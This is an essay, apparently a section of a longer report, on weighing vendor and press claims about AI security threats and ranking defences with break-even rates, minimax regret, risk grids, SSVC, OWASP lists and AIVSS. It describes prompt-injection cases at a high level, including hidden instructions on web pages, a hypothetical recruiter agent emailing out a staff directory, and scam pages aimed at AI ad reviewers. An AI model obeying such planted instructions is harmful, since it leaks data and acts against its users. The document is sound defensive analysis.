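A threat model doesn't avoid the problem. A company can list the attacks it wants to withstand and check whether it withstands them, but that doesn't show that it needed to withstand each one. Threat models tend to get longer because a successful attack will reveal that a company wrongly assumed attackers couldn't do something, but nothing will reveal that it wrongly assumed they could.

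Vendors often make the weaker claim that a defence improves security. Herley points out that even if customers who have the defence and similar companies that don't do equally well, the vendor can still explain the result in several ways. The defence may be a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference.

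The rarity of attacks can alone make it useless to compare firms that have a defence with firms that don't. Suppose 100 firms buy a perfect defence, 100 similar firms don't, and 1% of unprotected firms suffer a successful attack each year. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that neither group suffers one in the first year. For an attack that affects one user in a million each year, Herley estimates that a test would probably need millions of users over several years.

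His remedy is for the vendor to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, and to accept that the claim is wrong if those conditions hold and no difference appears. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because someone can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Calling the defence a "best practice" is no better, because that isn't a claim about outcomes.

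Herley's argument about necessity is convincing, but a buyer can usually decide without proving that a defence is unnecessary. The email firm only has to judge whether it faces more than 30 attempts a year. With one attempt in ten noticed, two years of empty logs gave an upper limit of 15 a year, which was a reason not to buy. Observations can therefore provide a reason to reject a defence, as long as the firm would notice a reasonable share of attacks. Where it would notice almost none, as with backdoors at many companies, Herley's ratchet works as he describes.

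### How one survey answer can add billions

Vendors and governments also use surveys to estimate losses, and these estimates can be far too high even if nobody inflates them deliberately. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) examined surveys of losses from online crime and concluded that nobody should trust these surveys.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national total. Suppose also that 19 people report losing $500 each, one reports losing $50,000, and the rest report no losses. The reported losses add up to $59,500, so the national estimate is $11.9 billion, and $10 billion of it comes from one person. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $2.9 billion.

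Mistakes of this kind don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate. The distortion is worse when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported losses are fictional. Victims may also be keener to answer, and if they are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold.

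Real surveys have come close to such errors. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed nearly 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated total losses of $15.6 billion, after excluding two answers. One was from a person who claimed to have lost $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". Including both answers would have added $37.3 billion. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that either losses dropped suddenly in 2006 or the data are very noisy. With the two answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with the other years. A few similar answers could therefore have inflated the 2004 and 2008 estimates, though this doesn't prove that they did.

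Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In the invented survey the mean is $2,975 and the median is $500, a ratio of about six. For US household wealth the ratio is about four, and even there researchers need a separate sample of rich households to get a reliable total. They would disregard any estimate that doesn't give the median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

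A small survey can also underestimate losses, because it may miss the few people with enormous ones. In their figures for US wealth, the richest 0.01% of households hold about 11% of the total, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. So the true figure could be very different from the published one, but a defender shouldn't assume that it is lower.

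Surveys about attacks on AI have the same weakness. In the 2022 survey, researchers accepted only about one in five of the AI system circumventions that practitioners reported as an attack on machine learning. If the survey had asked for dollar losses and nobody had read the descriptions, most of the total could have come from other kinds of incidents.

### From Google's scan to the trade press

Claims can also become stronger as publishers repeat them. In its April 2026 scan of public web pages, Google mostly found individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. It concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized" published research at scale. It also saw malicious cases rising and expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

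On 27 April, AI News (2026) opened its article on the same scan by stating that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had counted instructions on pages but had not observed any company's agent reading or obeying them. The article's main example is a recruiter's agent that emails out the staff directory after reading a candidate's website. The example begins with the word "Picture", so a careful reader can tell that it is hypothetical. But the article leaves out Google's finding that the attacks were unsophisticated, which makes the example look typical.

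Help Net Security changed the emphasis more subtly, turning Google's "uptick" into a "sharp uptick". The article did report that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. It also quoted Forcepoint's view that identical templates on several sites suggest "organized tooling". That's possible, but in their own scan, Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators wrote most of the injections and that a few templates accounted for nearly all cases. Shared wording might only mean that many site owners copied the same text to deter scrapers.

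SecurityWeek's headline, *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, accurately summarised both halves of the finding, and the article quoted Google's sentence about published research.

| Publisher | What it sells | How it described the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI models and agents, security services | Attackers are experimenting with limited sophistication, but will improve |
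| SecurityWeek | Advertising, events for security executives | Attacks are increasing but still unsophisticated |
| AI News | Trade shows on AI and on cybersecurity | Web pages are "actively hijacking" company agents |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' security products | Prompt injection is "being actively weaponized" |

Commercial interest explains only some of these differences. SecurityWeek and AI News both make money from security events, yet only one dropped the reassuring half of the finding. AI News didn't promote a particular defence. It advised companies to restrict what their agents can do, which needn't involve buying anything, and it criticised vendors whose monitoring tools reveal little about an agent's decisions. Competition for readers may have influenced the wording more than a wish to sell a defence did.

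Unit 42's phrase is harder to judge because "weaponized" is ambiguous. The cases support it if it means that criminals have published malicious instructions. A reader could also take it to mean that the attacks work, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success for its main example, the scam page aimed at AI ad reviewers.

### AI developers and researchers have interests too

Companies that build AI systems may want to play down flaws in their own products. Google sells agents that read web pages, so it benefits if customers believe attacks on such agents are still crude. An AI developer can also gain by describing a threat as serious. When Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distillation attacks, it used the case to argue for limits on chip exports.

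Academic researchers don't usually sell defences, but an attack that works 90% of the time is easier to publish than one that fails, which may be one reason so many papers assumed more powerful attackers than companies face. The critics of vendors have interests too. Florêncio and Herley worked at Microsoft, which sells both security products and software that people criticise as insecure. Their paper quotes a complaint by Anderson and colleagues that security vendors and law enforcement agencies have an interest in "under- or over-reporting", so readers can't assume that the bias always goes in one direction.

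*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) is one of several news reports on a dispute in October 2026 between Anthropic and Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools. Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through weaknesses in other companies' business software, without attacking Anthropic's models. It said the agents had reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

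Both companies had reasons to describe the intrusion in a way that suited them. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. One of its founders used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. A dramatic intrusion at a famous AI company would be good publicity for a new security firm, while Anthropic has to persuade customers that their data is safe.

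The two sides agreed on much of what happened. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

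Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral had followed the rules. Cathedral called the findings a "wake-up call for every company in America" in its draft report. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

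Anthropic and Cathedral disagreed about severity partly because they were measuring different things. Anthropic described what the researchers had reached, while Cathedral warned about what a hostile government could do with the same access, and both descriptions could be accurate. In terms of expected loss, they agreed that the attack had succeeded but used different values for the loss per success.

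The 12-hour figure also depends on when the timing starts. Anthropic said that the researchers had first spent several days unsuccessfully trying to break into its own software. If so, the whole effort took days, and the 12 hours cover only the part that worked. A company that wants to know how long it could hold out against such agents would need to count the failed attempts too.

The best outside evidence came from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition. The Washington Post, which broke the story, had asked him to review Cathedral's draft. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, Stamos thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said outside software connected to a company's systems is a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His comments support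 Cathedral's view that the flaws were real, but not its broader claims about national security. Stamos may have interests of his own, since Cognition makes AI coding agents that compete with Anthropic's coding tools.

The case gives defenders ranking attacks evidence that capable AI agents can break in through ordinary business software. It gives almost no evidence of how often anyone tries, because Cathedral attacked one company with permission. Anthropic said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

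### What a motive does to a claim

A vendor's motive affects how much a reader can learn from its claim alone, but it doesn't make the claim false. A locksmith who says a lock is easy to pick may be right, and the owner can check by watching someone pick it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a threat is serious. A vendor would warn about it with 95% probability if it were serious and 80% probability if it weren't, because warnings help sales either way. The warning should raise the reader's odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which moves the probability from 50% to 54%. This is very weak evidence that the threat is serious, but it is not evidence against it, so a vendor's warning is no reason to think the threat is small.

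A vendor's admissions deserve much more weight when they don't help its sales. Unit 42's statement that it knew of no successful attack on an AI ad reviewer is informative because a vendor that had seen one would very probably have said so. The statement doesn't prove that no such attack succeeded, since Unit 42 may not have been able to see one.

A vendor's motive also matters less when its evidence is specific. Unit 42 named the sites in its cases and published screenshots of the hidden instructions, so others could check the pages while they stayed up. Outsiders can't check its percentages, which come from private data.

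Google and a team led by Khodayari each searched a public archive, independently of Unit 42, and found the kinds of instructions that Unit 42 had described, including attempts to steal or destroy data. The searches did not confirm the vendor's figures for how common each aim was, and destructive commands made up a far smaller share of cases in the Khodayari team's scan than in Unit 42's account. A defender therefore shouldn't use the vendor's figures to rank these attacks.

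Vendors' data is often the only data available. Public archives contain no private email, and most companies won't give researchers access to their employees' inboxes. A security company that already filters the mail of thousands of customers could count hidden instructions much more easily than anyone else. Defenders routinely rely on such companies in ordinary software security.

Vendors' figures on software flaws are more trustworthy than those on AI attacks, mainly because many organisations track the same flaws. If one firm exaggerates, a competitor or a volunteer group can contradict it. Few organisations yet publish comparable counts of prompt injection. It would help if more vendors published counts, even if each vendor were biased, as long as they counted the same thing.

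Vendors' data can also understate the danger. A product can count only the attacks it detects, and a vendor has little reason to advertise the ones that got through. The email firm's vendor could therefore both exaggerate the number of attempts and understate their success rate.

### Checks a reader can apply

If a vendor says its customers face 200 attempts a year on average, the email firm should ask how many customers that covers and what the median is, even if it can't see the data. With 50 customers, the average would be about 200 if one bank received 9,000 attempts and the other 49 companies received about 20 each. An ordinary firm would then be well below the break-even rate of 30. Customers who bought the product early may also have had more reason to expect attacks than the email firm does.

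The vendor's counting method matters as much as the denominator, so the firm should find out what the vendor counts as an attempt and whether a person checked a sample. A vendor that relied on an AI model like the one in the GitHub census, without checking its labels by hand, could report a number more than 20 times too high without meaning to mislead.

Someone other than the publisher should be able to repeat the work. Anyone can download the web archive that Google searched, but matching Google's results would also require the same search phrases and the same judgements about what is malicious. No outsider can yet repeat Cathedral's test, because neither the software suppliers nor the flaws are public. Keeping a flaw secret until the supplier fixes it is reasonable, but Anthropic says the suppliers in this case have confirmed their fixes. Where secrecy is necessary, an outside reviewer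 such as Stamos is a reasonable substitute, especially if the publisher didn't choose the reviewer.

Herley's remedy also leads the reader to ask what result would make the vendor withdraw its claim. Almost no result would contradict "Attackers are increasingly targeting AI assistants". A count below 100 would contradict "You will receive at least 100 emails with hidden instructions in the next six months", provided that the firm can read the emails and judge them for itself. A vendor may reasonably refuse to promise an exact number, since attackers decide how often they attack. But if the vendor can't name any result that would make it withdraw the claim, the firm shouldn't use the claim to estimate the attempt rate.

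Finally, a product may do little about a threat even when the threat is real. A filter that blocks malicious web addresses could keep an assistant away from the scam page that Unit 42 found, but it won't remove instructions from the text of an email. A company that reacted to the Cathedral story by buying a prompt-injection filter would leave open the route that Cathedral's agents used. The email firm can test a product's effect directly, because its testers already have a set of emails with hidden instructions, 2% of which succeed, and can send them again with the product switched on.

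## Ranking attacks whose rates are unknown

A firm that has checked its vendors' claims still has to decide which defences to buy, usually from a single budget. It can start by working out, for each attack, whether the defence would pay for itself at the lowest plausible rate and at the highest. This section illustrates the method with an invented company that runs an AI assistant, trains a fraud detector partly on outside data, and sells access to its own model.

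### One company and four attacks

Every input in this table is an assumption. The rates are for successful attacks per year, not attempts. The company is rich enough to absorb any one of the losses, so only averages matter. A real company would have to get its ranges from logs, similar attacks or experts.

| Attack | Successes a year | Loss per success | Defence: yearly cost, share stopped | Break-even rate | Yearly gain from the defence, lowest to highest rate |
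|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.05–0.5 | $2 million | $60,000, 80% | 0.0375 | +$20,000 to +$740,000 |
| Poisoning | 0.0001–0.02 | $5 million | $20,000, 50% | 0.008 | −$19,750 to +$30,000 |
| Evasion | 2–10 | $20,000 | $100,000, 30% | 16.7 | −$88,000 to −$40,000 |
| Extraction | 0.01–0.2 | $1 million | $10,000, 40% | 0.025 | −$6,000 to +$70,000 |

The company should buy the defence against prompt injection. Its estimate of the attack rate spans a factor of ten, but even the lowest estimate is above the break-even rate, which is the defence's cost divided by the loss it prevents per attack. For evasion, the break-even rate is above the highest estimate, so the company should turn the defence down. For poisoning and extraction, the break-even rate falls within the estimated range, so the right choice depends on the true attack rate, which nobody knows.

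Ranking the attacks by expected loss would have given a different order. Evasion costs the company between $40,000 and $200,000 a year, while poisoning costs between $500 and $100,000, so evasion looks more urgent. But the evasion product stops too few attacks for its price. A product that stopped the same 30% for less than $12,000 would save more than it cost across the whole range of evasion losses. The company should therefore keep looking for a cheaper defence against evasion.

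### Minimax regret

For the two undecided defences, the company could use a rule called minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice in hindsight. The company works out the largest regret each option could produce, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If the company buys the poisoning defence and the true rate is 0.0001, the defence prevents $250 of losses for $20,000, a regret of $19,750. If the company doesn't buy it and the rate is 0.02, it misses a net saving of $30,000. For extraction, the regrets are $6,000 for buying and $70,000 for not buying. Under the rule, the company would buy both defences. If the budget covers only one, the extraction defence comes first, because going without it could cost more.

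The rule has a simple equivalent. Write l and h for the lowest and highest rates, C for the cost of the defence, e for the share it stops and L for the loss per success. Buying has the smaller worst regret when

C − l × e × L < h × e × L − C

which rearranges to

(l + h)/2 > C ÷ (e × L)

The right side is the break-even rate, so minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming the true rate is halfway between the two ends of its range. For poisoning, the midpoint is 0.01005, which is above the break-even rate of 0.008.

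The rule can mislead when a range covers several powers of ten, because the halfway point is then about half the highest rate, whatever the lowest one is. The company could lower the bottom of its poisoning range from one success in 10,000 years to one in a million years without changing the rule's recommendation. But if it lowered the top from 0.02 to 0.015, the worst regret from not buying would fall to $17,500 and the rule would favour not buying. The top of a range is often the number people have thought about least, and it may only be the highest rate that nobody in the meeting objected to.

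If every power of ten in the poisoning range is equally likely, the average rate is about 0.0038. At that rate the defence saves about $9,400 a year but costs $20,000, and there is only a 17% chance that the true rate is above break-even. The same assumption for extraction gives an average rate of 0.063, well above break-even, and a 69% chance that the defence pays for itself. Under this assumption, minimax regret probably gives the right answer for extraction and the wrong one for poisoning.

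Minimax regret is also odd in that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the company could also drop some of its existing data checks. That would save $15,000 a year but add $100 to its expected poisoning loss at the lowest rate and $20,000 at the highest. The worst regret is then $34,650 for buying the defence, $30,000 for changing nothing and $35,000 for dropping the checks. Under this rule the company would now change nothing, although dropping the checks has the largest worst regret of the three options and has no bearing on whether the defence works.

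### Grids of likelihood and impact

Many organisations instead rank risks with a grid, scoring each risk for likelihood and impact and then combining the two scores. Suppose the company gives a likelihood score of 1 to anything below 0.1 successes a year, 2 up to one a year and 3 above that. For impact, it gives 1 for losses up to $100,000, 2 up to $1 million and 3 above that. To get a single rate for each attack, it takes the geometric mean of the range (the square root of the product of the lowest and highest rates).

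| Attack | Middle rate | Likelihood × impact | Middle rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.16 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $316,000 |
| Evasion | 4.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | $89,000 |
| Poisoning | 0.0014 | 1 × 3 = 3 | $7,000 |
| Extraction | 0.045 | 1 × 2 = 2 | $45,000 |

Prompt injection rightly ranks first. But evasion and poisoning tie, although one costs over 12 times as much as the other, and extraction ranks below poisoning despite costing six times as much. If the company had used the midpoint of the extraction range, 0.105, extraction would have had a likelihood score of 2 and ranked second.

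These faults are typical of grids. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Cox also showed that a grid can do worse than a random ranking when probability falls as impact rises (as explained on the blog Eight to Late, 2009). This pattern is common, and the company's attacks fit it, since the most frequent one costs the company the least and the rarest costs it the most.

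Even so, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends grids to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, because they are easy to use and allow comparison between very different risks. It also acknowledges that ratings depend on how finely someone divides the risks. If the company split prompt injection, its biggest problem, into four equally common routes (email, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations), each would have a rate of about 0.04 and a score of 3. That would tie each route with poisoning, even though the attacks had not changed.

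When likelihood is too uncertain, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests trying a rating of low, medium or high vulnerability instead. For attacks on AI systems, vulnerability would mostly mean how easily an attempt succeeds, which laboratories can measure. But an easy attack that nobody attempts would then rank as high as one that criminals use every day.

### A decision tree for software flaws

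Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree and avoids multiplying scores. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out a version for organisations that have to install patches. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws.) An analyst answers four questions:

- Is there no evidence of exploitation, a public demonstration, or active use by real attackers?
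- Is the system's exposure small, controlled or open?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Is the effect on safety and on the organisation's mission low, medium, high or very high?

Each of the 72 possible combinations leads to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than normal maintenance, with overtime if necessary) or immediate. The company might answer as follows.

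| Attack | Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Impact | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Active | Open | Yes | Medium | Out-of-cycle |
| Evasion | Active | Open | Yes | Low | Out-of-cycle |
| Extraction | Active | Open | Yes | Low | Out-of-cycle |
| Poisoning | Public demonstration | Controlled | No | High | Scheduled |

The tree gives more weight to evidence of active use than to a public demonstration. Across the 24 combinations of the other three answers, going from no evidence to a demonstration raises the priority in six, while going from a demonstration to active use raises it in 19. A flaw known only from a demonstration is never rated "immediate", and the tree never defers a flaw in active use. This is a sensible way for a defender without base rates to use thin evidence, because one reliable report of an attack is much easier to get than a rate.

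But three of the company's four attacks end up with the same priority, including evasion, for which it has no defence worth buying. The tree has no question about what a defence costs or how well it works. That omission matters a great deal for prompt injection, which no patch removes, but little for flaws that can be patched, since patches usually cost little and remove the flaw.

The tree can still show how a partial defence would affect the priority. CERT/CC notes that a mitigation may change one of the answers and so lower the priority. If staff had to confirm the assistant's important actions, the company might no longer count prompt injection as automatable. If the assistant also read mail only from known senders, its exposure might fall from open to controlled. Either change alone would leave the priority at out-of-cycle, but together they would lower it to scheduled.

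CISA (2022) published its own version of the tree, with the outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act. It deliberately leaves out "unknown" as an answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA says this requires reliable historical evidence, which is usually missing for attacks on AI systems. An analyst who has no reports of backdoors at similar companies may record the same answer whether those companies searched thoroughly or never looked. CISA also warns that the exploitation answer describes the present and doesn't predict future attacks, so analysts should record when they gave it.

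### Lists made by vote

OWASP's lists of the ten biggest risks start from expert opinion. For the 2026 list for language-model applications, practitioners' votes carried three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one-quarter. Earlier editions did not use incident data to check the votes. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there was enough data to influence the ranking. The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override practitioners' judgement.

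The choice of weights matters because the practitioner vote and the incident data disagreed. Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or software rely on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Suppose prompt injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked tenth in the vote and second by incidents. If the vote counts three times as much as incidents, prompt injection averages 3.75 and misinformation 8, which puts prompt injection well ahead. With equal weights, the averages are 6.5 and 6, and misinformation moves ahead. OWASP may combine the two sources differently, but the order of any weighted list can depend on the weights in this way, and no data can settle how much a vote should count.

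The published list ranks poisoning fifth, down from fourth. Model extraction falls mostly under "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth to sixth and also covers attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. Classifier evasion has no entry of its own. The invented company's figures put extraction ahead of poisoning because the company sells access to a model and can defend against extraction cheaply. A list meant for everyone can't reflect either fact, so it is more useful for spotting forgotten risks than for deciding which defences to buy first.

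In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for AI agents, which it presented as a response to incidents (OWASP, 2025). OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners produced the list. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes the agent's goal.

### Scores for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) produces a number from 0 to 10. The draft, version 0.8, starts from a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws. It then adds an amount for what the agent can do. Assessors give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features, such as acting without human approval, having powerful tools and keeping memory between sessions. OWASP calculates the score as

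AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. Take a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent whose features add up to 6, with no mitigation. Its score is 8.0 if attackers are using it, 7.9 if someone has published a demonstration, and 6.5 if it is only theoretical.

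AIVSS therefore treats a demonstration as almost equal to a real attack, whereas the SSVC tree does the reverse. OWASP argues that attacks written in ordinary language need no technical preparation, and that AI tools can quickly turn a published demonstration into a working attack. That is plausible as a claim about effort, but it doesn't address whether attackers want to carry out the attack. In its scans, Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published the year before. The 0.1 difference between the two AIVSS scores gives defenders little help in separating attacks that happen from those that are only possible.

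The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A strong defence can lower the score by at most 33%, even if it prevents nearly every loss. The invented company's prompt-injection product, for example, cuts the expected loss by 80%. OWASP calls this limit provisional and says the designers set it by consensus and intend to adjust it as organisations report results. Until then, the change in score is not a reliable measure of what a defence is worth.

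OWASP warns against overinterpreting the decimals. It says that 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equal because both are "critical", while 6.8 and 7.2 differ meaningfully because they fall in different bands. Bands share a weakness with grids, since a small change in one input can move a flaw across a boundary.

The experts behind the scheme also disagree about the order of the risks. The AIVSS document ranks ten core risks by experts' assessment of their severity and puts manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. In a December 2025 survey of contributors, the same risk was among the top three. The closest match on OWASP's list for agents, goal hijack, is first. The highest and lowest average ratings in the survey differed by only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected. It could also mean that the experts' disagreements averaged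 out, or that they had little evidence for telling the risks apart.

### Defences that cover several attacks

All these methods rank attacks one at a time, which undervalues a defence that works against several. Suppose the company could require staff to confirm costly actions, such as large payments or bulk exports of records. This costs $40,000 a year in staff time and prevents 30% of the losses from prompt injection, poisoning and evasion. At the lowest rates, the yearly savings are

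0.3 × ($100,000 + $500 + $40,000) = $42,150

So confirmation pays for itself even if all three rates are at the bottom of their ranges. It wouldn't for any one attack alone, since the largest contribution, from prompt injection, is only $30,000. The total is also less uncertain than its parts if the company's errors are independent, because the company is unlikely to have overestimated all three rates.

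The company must avoid counting the same savings twice. If it has already bought the $60,000 product that stops 80% of prompt injections, only $20,000 of the loss from them remains at the lowest rate. Confirmation would then save $18,150, which is $21,850 less than it costs. At the highest rates it would still save $150,000, a net gain of $110,000. Adding confirmation is probably still right, but it is no longer certain to save more than it costs.

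Narrow permissions similarly protect against several causes of harm. An assistant that can't open the payroll database can't leak it, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. In the AIVSS document, the ability to act without approval is a main driver of six of the ten core risks, and access to tools is a main driver of four. Those links are based on the designers' judgement, not on incidents, but they fit how these attacks cause damage.

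Checks on where data came from (its provenance) are narrower. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change to either is obvious. An attacker would then have to alter the data before labelling or get a job as a labeller. Either way, the attacker could affect only new data, and the company could go back to an earlier version. A signature doesn't help if a document, such as a poisoned web page, was already malicious when the company collected it. A record of each document's source could help there, and an assistant's software could also use it to identify text that came from strangers.

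With a shared defence, unlike with separate products, a company loses its protection against several attacks at once if someone misconfigures the permission system.

### What these defences cost and achieve

By 2026 many people recommended such measures, but few had published figures on them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume attackers will eventually get past the model, and to limit what it can do and what its output can reach. Wilson similarly calls for enforceable limits on what AI systems can "access, decide and do" in OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new list. In the same announcement, OWASP welcomes several security vendors as sponsors, some of which sell products for enforcing such limits. But a company can remove a permission without buying anything, so this advice serves vendors less than most advice does.

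Google uses several of these defences in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes user confirmation, cleaning web addresses, and rules about which tools an assistant may use in sequence. Google can change these through simple configuration updates, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each improvement, which is the right test. Gavish reports that hardening has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figure for the reduction or for the cost of any defence.

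In the insurance research by Xu and colleagues, reviewing or isolating the riskiest 18.8% of coding runs cut estimated worst-case losses by 72%. If an assistant carries out 100,000 tasks a year and a person needs two minutes to review one, reviewing that share would take about 630 hours. At $60 an hour, this would cost about $38,000, close to the $40,000 assumed for the invented company. However, those runs weren't under attack, and an attacker would try to make a harmful action look routine. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully.

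### Whether invented ranges give false precision

A sceptic could object that the company made up its rates, so a regret of $19,750 is more precise than its inputs justify. People may trust such a figure more than a colleague's hunch, even when it is the same hunch multiplied by a price. Someone who wants a particular answer can also choose a range that produces it. Raising the top of the poisoning range from 0.015 to 0.02 changes the recommendation, and no evidence could show that either number is wrong.

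The usual reply is that a company can't avoid judging the rate. If it declines the $60,000 prompt-injection defence to save money, it is acting as if it expects fewer than one successful attack in about 27 years. A grid contains similar assumptions, but words such as "medium" obscure them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that grids can introduce errors at every stage of an assessment, and recommends quantitative methods wherever possible. It also acknowledges that quantitative methods have problems, such as missing or irrelevant inputs and feedback that arrives too late to correct the method.

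The reply is convincing only if the company checks how far each input would have to move to change the decision. The evasion product becomes worthwhile only above 16.7 successes a year, well over the assumed maximum of ten. The extraction decision holds under minimax regret unless the highest rate falls from 0.2 to below 0.04. The case for the prompt-injection defence is weaker than it first looked, because at the lowest rate the defence loses money if it stops less than 60% of attacks. Even so, the most the company can lose by buying it is $60,000, while going without it could cost $740,000. The poisoning decision changes if the highest rate falls by about a fifth, so the company should report it as undecided and leave out the $19,750.

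To make tuning harder, the company can have one group set the ranges and write down its reasons before another group asks vendors for prices. The people setting the top of the poisoning range then won't know that the decision depends on whether they write 0.015 or 0.02.

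## When to pay for measurement before paying for defence

The invented company still hasn't decided whether to buy the $20,000 poisoning defence, which loses $19,750 a year at the lowest plausible attack rate and gains $30,000 at the highest. The company could first pay for a measurement to narrow the range of plausible attack rates, but the measurement is worth its price only if the result could change what the company does.

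### What a perfect answer would be worth

Suppose the true rate is either 0.0001 or 0.02 successes a year, and the two are equally likely. Buying the defence then gains, on average,

0.5 × (−$19,750) + 0.5 × $30,000 = $5,125

so with no further information the company should buy. If it could learn the true rate first, it would buy only when the rate was high, and its average gain would be

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $30,000 = $15,000

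The difference, $9,875 a year, is the expected value of perfect information. No measurement of poisoning can be worth more than that to a company that cares only about averages. For a decision-maker who also cares about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes an alternative definition, the most that person should pay to learn the answer.

Real measurements are worth less because they can be wrong. If a study identifies the true rate 80% of the time, its value falls to $4,900. At 60% it is worth nothing, because a "low" result would still leave a 40% chance that the rate was high. The defence is worth buying whenever that chance is above 39.7%, so the company would buy it whatever the result.

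The company's other attacks show that the biggest risk isn't always the one to measure. Prompt injection has the largest expected loss, but its defence pays for itself across the whole estimated range, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. A better estimate wouldn't change the decision on evasion either, because that defence never pays for itself. For extraction, perfect information is worth $3,000 if the two ends of the range are equally likely. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) reports a related result from a mathematical model of network defence. Sensors were most valuable when the defender put the initial chance of a compromise at about 10%, because without them the defender would neglect such a threat.

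These values depend on the starting assumption too. If every power of ten in the poisoning range is equally likely, the company shouldn't buy the defence, and perfect information is worth only about $2,200 a year. A company that gets such different answers from two reasonable assumptions should be slow to commission an expensive study.

### Decoy systems

A decoy has no legitimate users, so a defender can record what strangers try on it without separating them from customers. It must be believable enough to hold an attacker's interest, but contained enough that the attacker can't use it to harm someone else. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes this balance as one of the main challenges of running a decoy network.

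Several groups have run decoys that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines, or similar software. They include GreyNoise (*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*), Zenity Labs (*Scanning for AI*), and Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026). *OllamaDrama* also describes a project called HIVE-AI.

| Decoys | Period | What they recorded | Source addresses |
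|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 64 in the two campaigns it describes |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was running, 31,000 reads of model lists | Over 1,400 |
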